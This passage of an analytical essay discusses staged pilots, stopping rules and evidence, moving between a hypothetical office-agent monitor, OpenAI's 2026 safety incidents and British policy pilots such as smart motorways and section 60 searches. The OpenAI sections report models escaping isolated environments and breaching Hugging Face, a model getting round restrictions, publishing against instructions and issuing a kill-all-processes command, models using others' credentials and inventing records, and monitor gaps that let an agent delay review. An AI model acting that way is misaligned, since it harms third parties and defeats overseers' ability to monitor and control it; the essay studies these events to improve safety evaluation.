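where $Y_{it}$ is the incident rate at site $i$ in period $t$, $\alpha_i$ is that site's usual level, $\beta_t$ is whatever changed everywhere in that period, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is noise. $D_{it}$ is 1 once the site has started, and $\theta$ is the measure's effect. Because the order is random, the sites with the worst recent record do not all go first, as they often did with Britain's speed cameras. An update to the agent that changed incidents equally everywhere would show up in $\beta_t$, so it would not distort $\theta$.

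With six batches starting four weeks apart, the last companies wait 20 weeks without the monitor. Once they have started, no company is left to compare with, so the design cannot measure a later decline as attackers learn. A single $\theta$ can also mislead if the effect changes over time. Starting in batches only slows the launch if nobody has the authority to halt the sequence when the results are bad.

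### Restoring the office agent's powers

Staged expansion means adding users, powers or volume in steps and deciding at each step whether to proceed, stop or go back. The office agent's developer could use it to restore email and then payments. Suppose 8% of tasks at full deployment will use email and 2% will use payments, together making up the one task in ten mentioned earlier. The second invented pilot has 60 companies with 100 users each, and each user again gives the agent 60 tasks over four weeks, for a total of 360,000 tasks.

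| Step | Unknown it reduces | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Draw the companies at random from the customer list | Whether the volunteers' results hold for other customers | Companies that refuse, and customers who join later |
| Give each alert reviewer a full-scale workload | How many real alerts hurried staff act on | Fatigue over months |
| Monitor none, half or all of a company's tasks, with 20 companies at each level | Learning and retrying inside a company | Effects that pass between companies |
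| Restore email for a random half of users | Incidents on email tasks, and on other tasks once the agent has email | Email to strangers |
| Restore payments of up to £50 for a random half of users | Incidents on small payments | Large payments, and fraud that takes weeks to prepare |

The monitor runs on half of the tasks, so it produces about 3,600 alerts, or 180 per working day, which is close to what each of the 200 reviewers would handle at full deployment. The developer could draw ten people at random from those it expects to hire, have each review alerts for two days, and have its engineers check every decision afterwards. If about 300 of the alerts are real, as the reweighted rates imply, the pilot could estimate $r$, the share of real alerts that staff act on correctly, to within about six percentage points. This estimate would replace the earlier guess of one half.

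In the email step, the agent may write only to people the user has written to before, and each message waits ten minutes so that the user can cancel it. Users with email will submit about 14,400 email tasks, half with the monitor and half without. Because only half of the users get email back, the pilot can also compare incident rates on ordinary filing and calendar tasks between users with and without email. Those rates may rise with email access, since AISI's agents had used internet access in ways that nobody intended.

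Before the step begins, the developer writes down a forecast and its stopping rules:

- The forecast is 1.5 to 4 incidents per 1,000 monitored email tasks. A result far below that range also calls for an investigation, because the reviewers may be failing to recognise a harmful email.
- Any serious incident switches email off for everyone until someone outside the product team has reviewed it.
- Twelve or more incidents in a week's 1,800 monitored email tasks have the same effect.
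- A new version of the agent or the monitor starts the step again.

The number 12 comes from the earlier bounds. With the full mix of users, the overall rate passes 2.0 per 1,000 if email and payment tasks have more than about 6 incidents per 1,000. If the true rate on email tasks is 6 per 1,000, the weekly limit has about an 87% chance of stopping the pilot during the four weeks. If the true rate is 2.5, the chance of a needless stop is about 1%.

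The rule about new versions resembles a proposal by Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports Alabi's view that every change in what an agent can do during a long task should prompt a fresh assessment of its abilities, its tools and whether it should continue. If every update restarts the count, a developer that updates weekly would never finish a four-week step.

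OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 shows why the rules for stopping a test have to be set before it starts. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an internal team saw in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet, and a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June. The evaluation continued, and the attack on Hugging Face followed in July. If OpenAI had written down beforehand that any contact with the internet would end the evaluation, the staff who saw the alerts would not have had to argue for stopping it.

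Now suppose the email step runs its course with 18 incidents on monitored email tasks and 36 on unmonitored ones. The monitored rate is 2.5 per 1,000, with a 95% interval from about 1.5 to 4.0. The monitor's estimated effect on email tasks is a 50% reduction, but the interval runs from 12% to 72%, or somewhat wider if companies differ. With payments still completely unknown, the ceiling on incidents at full deployment falls from about 203,000 a day to 43,000:

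$$0.9 \times 0.00155 + 0.08 \times 0.0025 + 0.02 \times 1 \approx 0.0216$$

If the reweighted rates hold, leaving half the tasks unmonitored will allow about 300 incidents that the monitor would have prevented. The developer could reduce that number by monitoring every ordinary task, where the first pilot has already shown an effect, but it would then no longer be able to test for spillovers.

The payments step takes longer because payments are less common. If 10 in 1,000 payments go wrong without the monitor, detecting whether the monitor halves that rate takes the 4,670 tasks per group calculated earlier, or ten to eleven weeks of payments. With a limit of £50 per task, at most £470,000 is at risk, even if every payment goes to the wrong person. The developer can set that sum aside to repay people.

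The limit also makes serious financial harm almost impossible, so finding no serious incidents would be weak evidence of safety. The developer could instead count the wrong payments that would have been serious at £5,000, then raise the limit to £500 and later to £5,000, making a new decision each time. Each increase would require less extrapolation than going straight from no payments to unlimited ones. Results at a low limit can still mislead, because a fraudster who would ignore £50 may find £5,000 worth the effort.

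### A long-running model at OpenAI

OpenAI's long-running model went through similar steps in 2026, but OpenAI paused staff access at one point because the model had got round its restrictions. This was the model behind an announcement that AI had disproved a geometry conjecture posed by Paul Erdős. Earlier models mostly gave up when they met an obstacle, so tests built for them were unlikely to reveal what a more persistent model would do. OpenAI also found that a sequence of actions could be unacceptable even when each action looked acceptable by itself.

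After pausing access, OpenAI found that the model was worse at remembering instructions in long sessions and trained it to remember them better. The new monitor reads the whole session. When it pauses a session, the user reviews what happened and may let the model continue. The measure therefore depends partly on users, who may start to click "continue" out of habit if they see many false alarms.

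Several quiet weeks followed the return of limited access. OpenAI had made the first version of the safeguards conservative and has since adjusted them to interrupt less often. It says this did not weaken them, but evidence about the first version may not fully apply to later versions.

Apart from those weeks, the evidence for the new safeguards comes from replaying a small set of earlier failures. OpenAI notes that the model might not repeat its bad action in the replay, partly because of randomness and an imperfect reconstruction. A replay in which the model behaves well doesn't test whether the monitor would have caught the bad action.

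One of the missed actions that OpenAI judged low in severity was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on that machine if it hadn't timed out. Perhaps little of value was running there. A safety team should still grade such a case by what the model attempted, because a similar command may succeed next time.

### Why a replay can flatter a monitor

Engineers who build a monitor after studying a set of failures will naturally build one that catches those failures, so its success on that set is weak evidence that it will catch others. How much this matters depends on how often future failures will be of a kind nobody has seen.

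The statistician I. J. Good published a simple estimate of this in 1953, and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If $n$ failures include $n_1$ kinds that occurred exactly once, then the chance that the next failure is of a new kind is roughly

$$u \approx \frac{n_1}{n}$$

Suppose the office agent's developer has 20 recorded failures, and eight of them are the only one of their kind. About 40% of future failures would then be new. If the monitor catches 95% of the familiar kinds and 40% of new ones, a replay gives 95%, but real use would give

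$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.73$$

The estimate depends on future failures coming from the same mix as past ones, so the true figure could be worse for a more capable model. A developer can measure part of the gap between the estimate and the true figure by building the monitor with older failures and testing it on newer ones that its engineers have not seen. However, the engineers can't use the newest failures to improve the monitor until the test is over.

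In October 2026 OpenAI tested its expanded monitoring system on a replay of a much larger failure, the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the system and its tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment. Business Today reports that this was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems in the real incident. OpenAI believes the warning would have given its staff time to intervene, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

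That may well be right, and 30 hours is a lot of time. But Diario TI's *OpenAI*, an article from a Spanish-language technology site, points out that OpenAI ran the reconstruction itself and that nobody has published an independent validation. The monitors for misaligned behaviour had also been off during the original evaluation, so the replay combines the benefit of switching monitors on with the benefit of improving them. An older monitor might have raised the alarm too. Recorded agents also cannot react to being watched. As in a log-only trial, the record cannot show what would have happened once someone acted on the alert.

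Whether someone acts on an alert depends on the time of day and the kind of work. Diario TI reports that only alerts from frontier training can wake a responder at any hour. OpenAI has limited other alerts to working hours because of false alarms, and alerts for internal use of its coding agent are off. OpenAI says it is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

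A live case from September is better evidence in one respect, since OpenAI had not designed the monitors for it. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But it is only one case, and people mostly hear about the escapes that monitors detect.

To look for misses, OpenAI takes a random 5% of the traffic that its cheapest detector does not flag and sends it to a more thorough reviewer. Each case the reviewer finds represents about 20, so three cases would suggest that the detector had missed about 60. This method cannot find cases that the reviewer also misses.

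Outside testers found gaps that a replay would be unlikely to reveal. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the version of OpenAI's monitoring system in place until 21 July, before the expansion. They found that about 10% of the coding traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. The monitor also reviewed an agent's work only after the agent handed control back to the user, so an agent could delay the review by continuing to work. If the same system watched the long-running model, some of that model's quiet weeks may have been monitored less closely than they seemed. METR and Redwood describe their exercise as a pilot, in which OpenAI could withhold confidential findings. They did not test the later changes.

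OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that monitors can miss misbehaviour, that blocking an action hides what the model would have done next, and that results from OpenAI's own researchers may not hold for other users. To find new kinds of failure, OpenAI gives auditing agents a lot of computing power and lets them alter tasks until a model misbehaves. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost ones. Failures found this way are also a harder test for a monitor than incidents its designers already know about.

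### Reviews at each stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out the company's safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, describes each stage in more detail. During research, frontier models train without access to the live internet. During internal deployment, staff can let a model use more of the internet, Slack, code and company systems, so OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour, system-level safeguards and monitoring. During external deployment, the public can use the model, including people with bad intentions.

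This order leaves the company with fewer possible causes to examine if incidents rise after a move. Moving from research to internal deployment mostly restores the model's powers while the users remain OpenAI's own staff, and moving to external deployment mostly changes the users and the volume. Each stage still lacks overlap with the one before it, since a model's behavior in offline training is little evidence of what it will do with email.

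The safety measure also changes at the second move. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's monitor for outside users of its models with critical cyber abilities can pause a conversation but, unlike the internal monitor, does not routinely send cases to the company's human reviewers. The internal stage therefore gives only partial evidence about the external monitor.

According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI now halts training work automatically if a monitor detects that the model has reached the internet. In research work, another control cuts off the model's further output within 35 seconds of a stop instruction. Automatic stopping deals with the problem of the June alert, at least for failures that a monitor can recognise.

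OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are structured arguments backed by evidence, like those that aviation and nuclear power use. OpenAI calls this standard aspirational and doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those in these industries.

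The restart after the Hugging Face attack followed a similar plan, which OpenAI announced in August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI resumed smaller runs first and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI also assessed individual workloads before letting them resume. Smaller runs can reveal a fault in the safeguards, but they can't show whether the largest run is safe, because a larger run may produce a model that behaves differently.

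### The GPT-4o update

Widening a pilot in careful stages does not help with a fault that nobody measures. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In May, OpenAI wrote that its standard tests had looked good and that the small number of users who tried the update beforehand seemed to like it. OpenAI had released the update even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. It had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

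A larger user test would probably have made things worse. People tend to like flattery, so the fault could raise the score that OpenAI was using to judge the update. More users would then have made the company more confident that the update was good. The office agent's developer would make the same mistake if it judged sessions by user ratings, because an agent that falsely reports an invoice as paid will get a good rating until the user finds out that it wasn't.

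OpenAI has since described a method that looks for signs in users' reactions that a model has failed them, including signs the users are not aware of. The method could find many unexpected faults, but flattery may be hard for it to detect because a flattered user may react with pleasure. In 2025, expert testers had noticed something that did not show up in the numbers. OpenAI said afterwards that it would block a launch over concerns like theirs even when user tests looked good, which seems the right lesson.

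### Arguments over gradual deployment

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists learning from iterative deployment among the company's core principles. Some failures appear only when real people use a system for real work, and it is better to find them with a few hundred users than with millions. The long-running model is one example, and the GPT-4o update is in a way another, because real use revealed in days a problem that earlier tests had missed. The Bayesian argument also supports gradual extension, provided there are good grounds for confidence at the start.

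One objection to a pilot is that it may put people at risk who haven't agreed to take part. Users of the office agent agreed to try it, but the person who receives a harmful email did not. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's evaluation either. A developer can respond with spending limits, delayed messages and compensation, or at first restore email only between people who have agreed to take part. These precautions are worthwhile, but each makes the pilot less like full deployment. When compensation can't repair a harm, developers should accept weaker evidence and wait longer before switching on the ability that could cause it.

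Going back is also sometimes impossible. In one of its early failures, OpenAI's long-running model published a technique for training small language models on a public site, although its instructions were to share the result only inside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries in the same contest cite it, including one from a rival company's model. This seems to have harmed nobody, and other researchers gained a useful method. If the model had published private data or a working attack, closing the submission would have been just as ineffective.

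The best way to widen a pilot is to sort the agent's powers by how easily someone can undo their effects, and to restore the reversible ones first. For example, the developer might let the agent draft emails long before letting it send them. The developer eventually has to allow some irreversible actions, though, and a smooth record on reversible ones is only limited evidence that this will be safe.

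In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's decision to pause the long-running model but worried about what the company would learn from it. In his view, iteration can work if developers use it to find the underlying problem, but patching each new symptom leaves them "sitting on a time bomb". OpenAI trained the model to remember its instructions, which addresses a cause, and also used a monitor, which mostly contains the results. A deeper cause emerged a month later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in some training runs OpenAI had rewarded models after they exploited their environment, which can reinforce the habit. Investigating a failure can uncover such a cause, but a monitor that only blocks the behaviour would leave it in place.

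Commercial pressure makes this harder, because a company earns money from proceeding and rarely from going back. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions, so everyone involved is part of the company that wants to launch. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. However, OpenAI has sometimes accepted delays. After the September escape, it stopped training its most advanced models for 11 days.

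OpenAI's other reply is to let outsiders check. It has signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, and that the programme appears much more restrictive. The programme is itself a pilot that withholds some powers from the assessors. Any problems they find will be useful to know about despite these limits, but if they find none, others will need to know which systems the assessors could examine and whether they could publish without OpenAI's approval.

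## How governments have acted on pilots

A minister who has promised a policy has much the same incentive to go ahead as a company with a product to launch. When Jowell reviewed British government pilots in 2003, he counted well over 100 that departments had finished in the previous five years or were still running. The civil servants and ministers he interviewed all supported piloting, but ministers were often reluctant to delay a policy for research they expected to confirm it. If a policy had been publicized enough, it could be impossible to delay or change.

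Jowell distinguished impact pilots, which measure what a policy achieves, from process pilots, which test how best to deliver it. He recommended that departments say beforehand which kind they are running and let the pilot finish before extending the policy. He also suggested that the ministers and officials closest to the policy consider staying out of decisions about the pilot's methods and the release of its findings. He wanted departments to count a pilot as a success if it reveals that a policy is flawed, because the pilot may have prevented a larger failure.

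Some of his own case studies did not meet this standard. Earnings Top-Up, a benefit for low-paid workers without children, ran in eight areas from 1996 to 2000. Officials chose areas where they expected it to have the most impact. The government changed during the pilot, and the new one preferred a tax credit and a national minimum wage. The minimum wage then raised some young recipients' pay above the limit for the benefit, so the labour market had changed by the time the pilot ended.

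Scottish officials piloted a criminal sentence that combines drug treatment with regular drug tests, although England had already piloted it. They began a phased national roll-out based on interim findings, partly because England and Wales had gone ahead. Rushing a pilot can also make a good policy look bad. Researchers told Jowell about pilots so short that their results pointed to failure, which later results contradicted.

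### Testing, demonstrating or starting a policy

Ettelt, Mays and Allen (2015), in *The multiple purposes of policy piloting and their consequences*, examined three English health and social care pilots using 31 interviews and more than 50 policy documents. They distinguish four purposes. A pilot can be an experiment to find out whether a policy works, a demonstration by capable sites of how to do it well, the first stage of a roll-out, or a chance to learn how to run a policy that is still taking shape. All three pilots had more than one purpose.

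The purpose affects how officials choose the sites, and therefore what the results can support.

| Purpose | Likely sites | What good results support | What poor results support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Typical places, with a comparison group | The policy works in places like these | It does not work well enough in places like these |
| Demonstration | The most capable places | It can work in skilled hands | Serious doubt that it will work elsewhere |
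| Early implementation | As many places as possible | Ordinary staff can run it | Delivery needs repair, though the idea may be sound |
| Learning | Varied places, with a policy that keeps changing | The latest version deserves a proper test | Some versions are not worth continuing |

A demonstration can therefore give stronger evidence that a measure fails than that it works, unless its sites were already preventing most of the harm in other ways.

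The Whole System Demonstrators, one of the three pilots, was meant to be both an experiment and a demonstration. Its randomised trial, with over 6,000 participants at three sites, tested equipment that monitors patients' symptoms at home or raises an alarm when they need help. Some local managers had applied because they expected to show others how to use the equipment, but the trial excluded their existing users. Meanwhile, the Department of Health paid for a network that encouraged other parts of the health service to consider buying the equipment, which presumed that it worked while the trial was still testing whether it did.

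The department announced early results in December 2011, including a 45% lower death rate among patients with the monitoring equipment, and began a campaign to bring such technology to three million people. A 2013 economic analysis put the cost at about £92,000 for each year of healthy life gained, roughly three times the health service's usual limit. A demonstration could have shown that the equipment was usable, but the decision to buy it for millions of people depended on this cost estimate, which came after the campaign had started.

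In the Individual Budgets pilots, 13 councils gave randomly chosen people money to arrange their own social care. Less than a year in, a new minister, Ivan Lewis, announced that individual budgets would become national policy. Councils then had to prepare for the roll-out while explaining to the control group why they could not have a budget yet. In 2008, two years after the announcement, the evaluators reported that budgets gave people more control over their care, but that older people with budgets had lower psychological wellbeing than those with ordinary services. This was a good reason to treat older people differently in the national policy.

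Officials set up the Partnerships for Older People Projects to learn from more than 600 local projects, then decided they wanted to know whether the programme as a whole worked. By then the evaluators could no longer select control groups, so they had to build a comparison from a national household survey. Even a perfect comparison would have given only the average effect across hundreds of different projects.

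Ettelt and colleagues chose pilots with unusually thorough evaluations, so ordinary pilots probably have even less influence on decisions. They think officials used evaluation mainly to win over critics of policies the government already favoured. In *Policy experiments*, Ettelt similarly concludes that governments find it hard to experiment in the scientific sense, as the psychologist Donald Campbell had anticipated in 1969. This affects which findings officials look for and how long they wait for them, though it does not make the findings false.

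### The M42 and the motorways that followed

In September 2006, England's Highways Agency began opening the hard shoulder, the emergency lane at the side of a motorway, to ordinary traffic on 17 kilometres of the M42 near Birmingham. It opened the lane only at busy times and after operators had checked that it was safe. The speed limit when the lane was open was 50 mph, which the agency later raised to 60. Drivers in trouble could pull into emergency refuges, lay-bys with a phone and cameras, about every 500 metres.

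The agency hired the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald to evaluate the pilot. The firm's *M42 ATM Monitoring and Evaluation* (2009) reports that accidents involving injury fell from 5.08 a month to 1.83. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain a drop of that size. But Mott MacDonald wrote that the monitoring period was too short for conclusive evidence on safety, which would need at least three years of data.

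The open shoulder may not have caused the whole drop either. The agency had introduced compulsory variable speed limits on the same stretch nine months earlier, and a new toll motorway had changed traffic in the area in 2004. A comparison with the years before all three changes cannot separate their effects.

According to ITS International's *UK defaults hard shoulder running expand motorway capacity*, nobody had died on the pilot stretch since the scheme opened. This was encouraging but weak evidence about deaths. If the stretch carried 120,000 vehicles a day and British motorways have about one death per 700 million vehicle miles, an ordinary motorway of the same length would go a whole year without a death about half the time, and three years about one time in seven.

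In January 2009 the transport secretary, Geoff Hoon, told Parliament that "successful trials on the M42" had allowed the government to open hard shoulders safely. He announced a programme of up to £6 billion that included opening them on other busy motorways. The evaluators' three years would have ended eight months later. The agency was also already changing the design for the new schemes by increasing the distance between refuges to about 800 metres.

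The larger change came in 2014, when the agency began opening all-lane running motorways, which use the hard shoulder as a permanent traffic lane. Edmund King, president of the AA, a motoring organisation, says in TransportXtra's *Smart motorways here to stay but with extra safety features* that the roll-out had refuges every 2,500 metres. Official plans for 2009 show that the spacing widened in more than one step. To see what the spacing means for a driver, suppose a failing car can coast 500 metres and may break down anywhere between two refuges.

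| Design | Distance between refuges | Shoulder open to traffic | Failing cars that reach a refuge |
|---|---|---|---|
| M42 pilot, 2006 | 500 m | At busy times | 100% |
| Plans in 2009 | About 800 m | At busy times | 63% |
| M4 scheme approved in 2016 | 1,850 m on average | Always | 27% |
| All-lane running, as King describes it | 2,500 m | Always | 20% |
| Standard for new schemes from 2020 | About 1,200 m where feasible | Always | 41% |

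The last column shows how much a change in one support factor could matter. It does not forecast casualties, because many cars can go further than 500 metres and other drivers usually avoid a stopped car. The permanent lane was also new. On the M42, a driver who broke down at night could stop on the shoulder, and nobody drove along it at 70 mph. The pilot therefore did not test all-lane running at quiet times.

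In June 2016, Parliament's Transport Committee objected to the government's plan to convert about 300 miles of hard shoulder into permanent lanes, in 30 schemes worth £6 billion, according to Construction Enquirer's *MPs slam smart motorway plans to lose hard shoulders* (2016). The Committee's chair, Louise Ellman, accepted that the M42 design had worked but said that later versions had "gradually lowered the standard specification", as Road Safety GB's *Motorway hard shoulders shouldn’t be used as permanent lanes* reports. She rejected the department's view that all-lane running was a safe, incremental change. Refuges were scarce and small, and too many drivers ignored the red X that closes a lane.

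There was also a reasonable case for removing the hard shoulder. Simon Benfield of the engineering firm Ramboll told Construction Enquirer that it felt safer than it was, and that over 1,500 people were killed or injured on hard shoulders every year. Removing the shoulder removes those accidents but adds others in the traffic lanes. The M42 pilot could not show which effect was larger, because it kept the shoulder for most of the day.

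The government replied in September that there was growing evidence that all-lane running was safe, and its roads company agreed to review the spacing of refuges. The government had just approved the M4 scheme, whose average refuge spacing of 1.85 kilometres was criticised by the RAC, another motoring organisation. Ellman accused the department of "blatantly ignoring" the Committee's concerns, according to Road Safety GB. Logistics Manager's *Growing evidence that all lane running is safe* reports that the Committee repeated its call for a halt, but the government continued.

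In March 2020 the Department for Transport's *Smart motorway safety evidence stocktake and action plan* reduced the standard distance between refuges to three quarters of a mile where feasible, and at most a mile. It also promised faster installation of equipment that detects stopped vehicles. The government decided at the same time that all new smart motorways would use all-lane running. It also planned to convert the motorways that still worked like the M42, because a lane that is only sometimes a hard shoulder can confuse drivers. A pilot on a single stretch might understate this confusion, because regular users can learn its rules.

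The Committee returned to the subject in 2021. Road Safety Knowledge Centre's *The roll-out and safety of smart motorways (report)* explains that five years of safety data existed for only 29 of the 141 miles of all-lane running opened before 2020. This time the government agreed, in its reply in the Transport Committee's *Rollout and safety of smart motorways* (2022), to wait for five years of data from the older roads before starting construction on any more schemes. It also committed £390 million to more than 150 extra refuges, or up to £2.6 million each. It denied that its decision in 2020 had been premature. In April 2023 it cancelled the remaining planned schemes, citing cost and a lack of public confidence.

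The safety figures do not fully support the critics. According to National Highways' *National emergency area retrofit*, all three types of smart motorway have lower overall rates of death and serious injury than conventional motorways. National Highways runs these roads, but the Office of Rail and Road, the regulator, checked the safety data in 2021. The Committee itself advised against bringing back the hard shoulder, because the lost capacity could push drivers onto more dangerous local roads.

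However, comparing types of road does not measure the effect of removing a shoulder, because engineers converted some of the busiest motorways and added speed controls and detection equipment. The government also acknowledged in 2022 that smart motorways were as safe as conventional ones, or safer, in most ways "but not in every way". The main exception is the risk of hitting a vehicle stopped in a traffic lane, which closely spaced refuges and a part-time shoulder had limited on the M42. National Highways has since installed stopped-vehicle radar on every all-lane running motorway, many of which opened without it.

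A developer could repeat this sequence with the office agent. The developer might pilot the monitor with a person reviewing every pause, then let some sessions resume automatically to save money, and later most of them. Each change would look small compared with the previous version, and the developer might still be citing the 60% figure from the pilot.

### Searches without suspicion

Drivers in the M42 pilot did not get everything that drivers on the later roads did. In 2019, the Home Office began a pilot that instead gave police their new powers in full, but only in certain places. Section 60 of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994 allows officers in England and Wales to search people for weapons without suspecting them individually. An officer must first authorise searches for a particular area and a limited time, usually because violence is expected. Since 2014, forces had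 followed a voluntary scheme with stricter conditions than the Act.

At the end of March 2019 the home secretary, Sajid Javid, relaxed two of these conditions for seven forces. Inspectors could now authorise the searches, which the scheme had reserved for much more senior officers. An inspector needed to believe only that serious violence "may" happen, not that it "will". The trial was to last up to a year, with a review after six months.

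Javid's successor, Priti Patel, extended the pilot to all 43 forces in August, less than five months after it began, and loosened more of the conditions. The six-month review could not have informed that decision because it was not yet due. In July 2021 the government announced that it would make the relaxation permanent, and in May 2022 it did. Kenya's ministry likewise hired its 18,000 teachers, and Australia's parliament passed its age limit, before their trials had produced results.

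The August decision also made later evaluation harder. Every force could now use the relaxed conditions, so evaluators no longer had a comparison group under the old ones. A simple count of searches would also be misleading, because most of the increase came before the pilot. Section 60 searches rose from about 2,500 in the year to March 2018 to about 13,000 the next year and 18,000 the year after that. About 4% of searches in the year to March 2020 led to an arrest.

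The searches could have worked despite a low arrest rate, since police also hope to deter people from carrying knives. Testing for deterrence requires comparing violence in places with more and fewer searches. Home Office researchers did this for an earlier campaign in London and reported in 2016 that a large increase in weapons searches had no discernible effect on crime at borough level. Their study could not rule out small or very local effects, but it made a proper test of the new powers more important.

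The choice of forces also meant that the pilot could not establish that the benefits of the powers would outweigh the harms in the other 36 forces. The seven pilot forces accounted for more than 60% of recorded knife crime, so they were a sensible place to start if the powers worked. But violence may fall anyway in forces chosen for a high rate of it, as crashes did on roads chosen for speed cameras. In a force with little knife crime, the same powers have fewer stabbings to prevent, while an innocent person who is searched still loses time and perhaps some trust in the police. Black people also bear much more of this harm than white people, because police search them far more often under section 60.

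The Home Office could have extended the powers while still testing their effect. For example, it could have chosen 18 of the remaining forces at random to start in August and had the other 18 start a year later, as in a stepped-wedge design. The comparison would have been imprecise for serious violence, which varies a lot between forces, but it would have separated the effect of the new conditions from the national trend.

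### A second trial before the roll-out

Some funders require a promising programme to pass a second, more realistic trial before they pay to expand it. The Education Endowment Foundation, which the British government set up with a £125 million grant in 2011, does this for school programmes in England. An efficacy trial first tests a programme under good conditions, usually with its developers closely involved. An effectiveness trial then tests a version that many schools could use, in more schools and with less help from the developers. Independent evaluators run the trials, and the foundation publishes the results, favourable or not.

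The foundation converts test scores into months of extra progress. Four well-known programmes had these results:

| Programme | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Nuffield Early Language Intervention | 4 months | 3 months |
| Philosophy for Children | 2 months | 0 months |
| Switch-on Reading | 3 months | 0 months |
| Accelerated Reader | 3 months | 0 months |

Only one of the four programmes kept most of its effect. The four are not a random sample, so one in four can't be taken as the foundation's success rate, but they show what a government would have risked by expanding programmes after the first trial. The government expanded the language programme from 2020, and about two thirds of England's primary schools took it up.

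Luck can explain some of these declines. Suppose 100 programmes enter first trials and 20 of them work. If a trial detects 80% of working programmes and wrongly passes 2.5% of the others, 18 will pass, of which 16 work and two do not. A second trial with the same accuracy would pass about 13 of the 18. If only four or five passed, either the first trials were less reliable than this or the programmes became less effective when more schools ran them.

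Even two trials leave some doubt. In 2019 the education researchers Hugues Lortie-Forgues and Matthew Inglis looked at 141 large trials from the foundation and its American counterpart. The average effect was 0.06 standard deviations, while the average confidence interval was 0.30 wide. A programme with a result of zero months may therefore still have a small benefit, which could be worth having if the programme is cheap.

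The second trial also takes time. The language programme's first results came out in 2016 and its second in 2020, and children in most schools went without it in between. Delaying a safety measure does more damage if people are already exposed to the harm. A developer that has not yet switched on a dangerous capability can avoid much of that damage by leaving it off until the second trial ends.

### Guidance and its limits

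In the three pilots that Ettelt and colleagues studied, the aims of the evaluation were neither obvious nor stable. They point out that the 2011 edition of the Magenta Book, the Treasury's guidance to British government departments on evaluating policies, suggested that the aims of evaluating a pilot "may be fairly obvious". In *Advice on commissioning external academic evaluations of policy pilots*, Ettelt and Mays (2015) list clarifying the reason for piloting as the first thing to consider.

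The Magenta Book's 2020 edition asks departments to plan the evaluation while designing the policy, and to put more effort into evaluating policies that are costly, risky or new. An evaluation may have to cover how staff deliver the policy, what difference it makes and whether it is worth the money. Early planning is especially useful for pilots, because a department can still choose areas at random or arrange for some to start later. The evaluators of the older people's projects lost that chance when officials changed their minds about what they wanted to know.

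The guidance does not prevent a minister from acting early, and departments have often ignored it. In 2019 a government unit found that only 8% of the £432 billion in spending on major projects had robust plans for measuring impact. The government has since created a team to improve evaluation, and in 2024 it opened a public registry of evaluations, 21 years after Jowell recommended a central store of pilot reports. The registry makes it harder to hide a disappointing pilot, but it does not require anyone to wait for the result.

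Evaluation had the clearest effect when an official or funder was willing and still able to change something. Jowell describes a pilot of stop-smoking services in which vouchers for a week's free nicotine replacement did not work well, so the Department of Health made the treatment available on prescription instead. The Education Endowment Foundation's second trials similarly test something close to what schools will receive while there is still a choice about paying for it.

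The government did not have to wait for three years of data before announcing the roll-out, so Mott MacDonald's warning about the M42 only documented the gap between the evidence and the decision. The Transport Committee's first report had little more effect for the same reason. Campaigners and MPs could still use the record later, pointing to refuges every 500 metres and asking why new roads had so few. The Committee's *Pause Smart Motorway roll-out until safety can be delivered and assured* said that, under the existing rules, engineers could change a motorway's design without any independent assurance of its safety. The Committee wanted the Office of Rail and Road to assess such changes first, as it already did for railways. The government accepted the pause and the extra refuges, but promised only to investigate the benefits of independent assessment.
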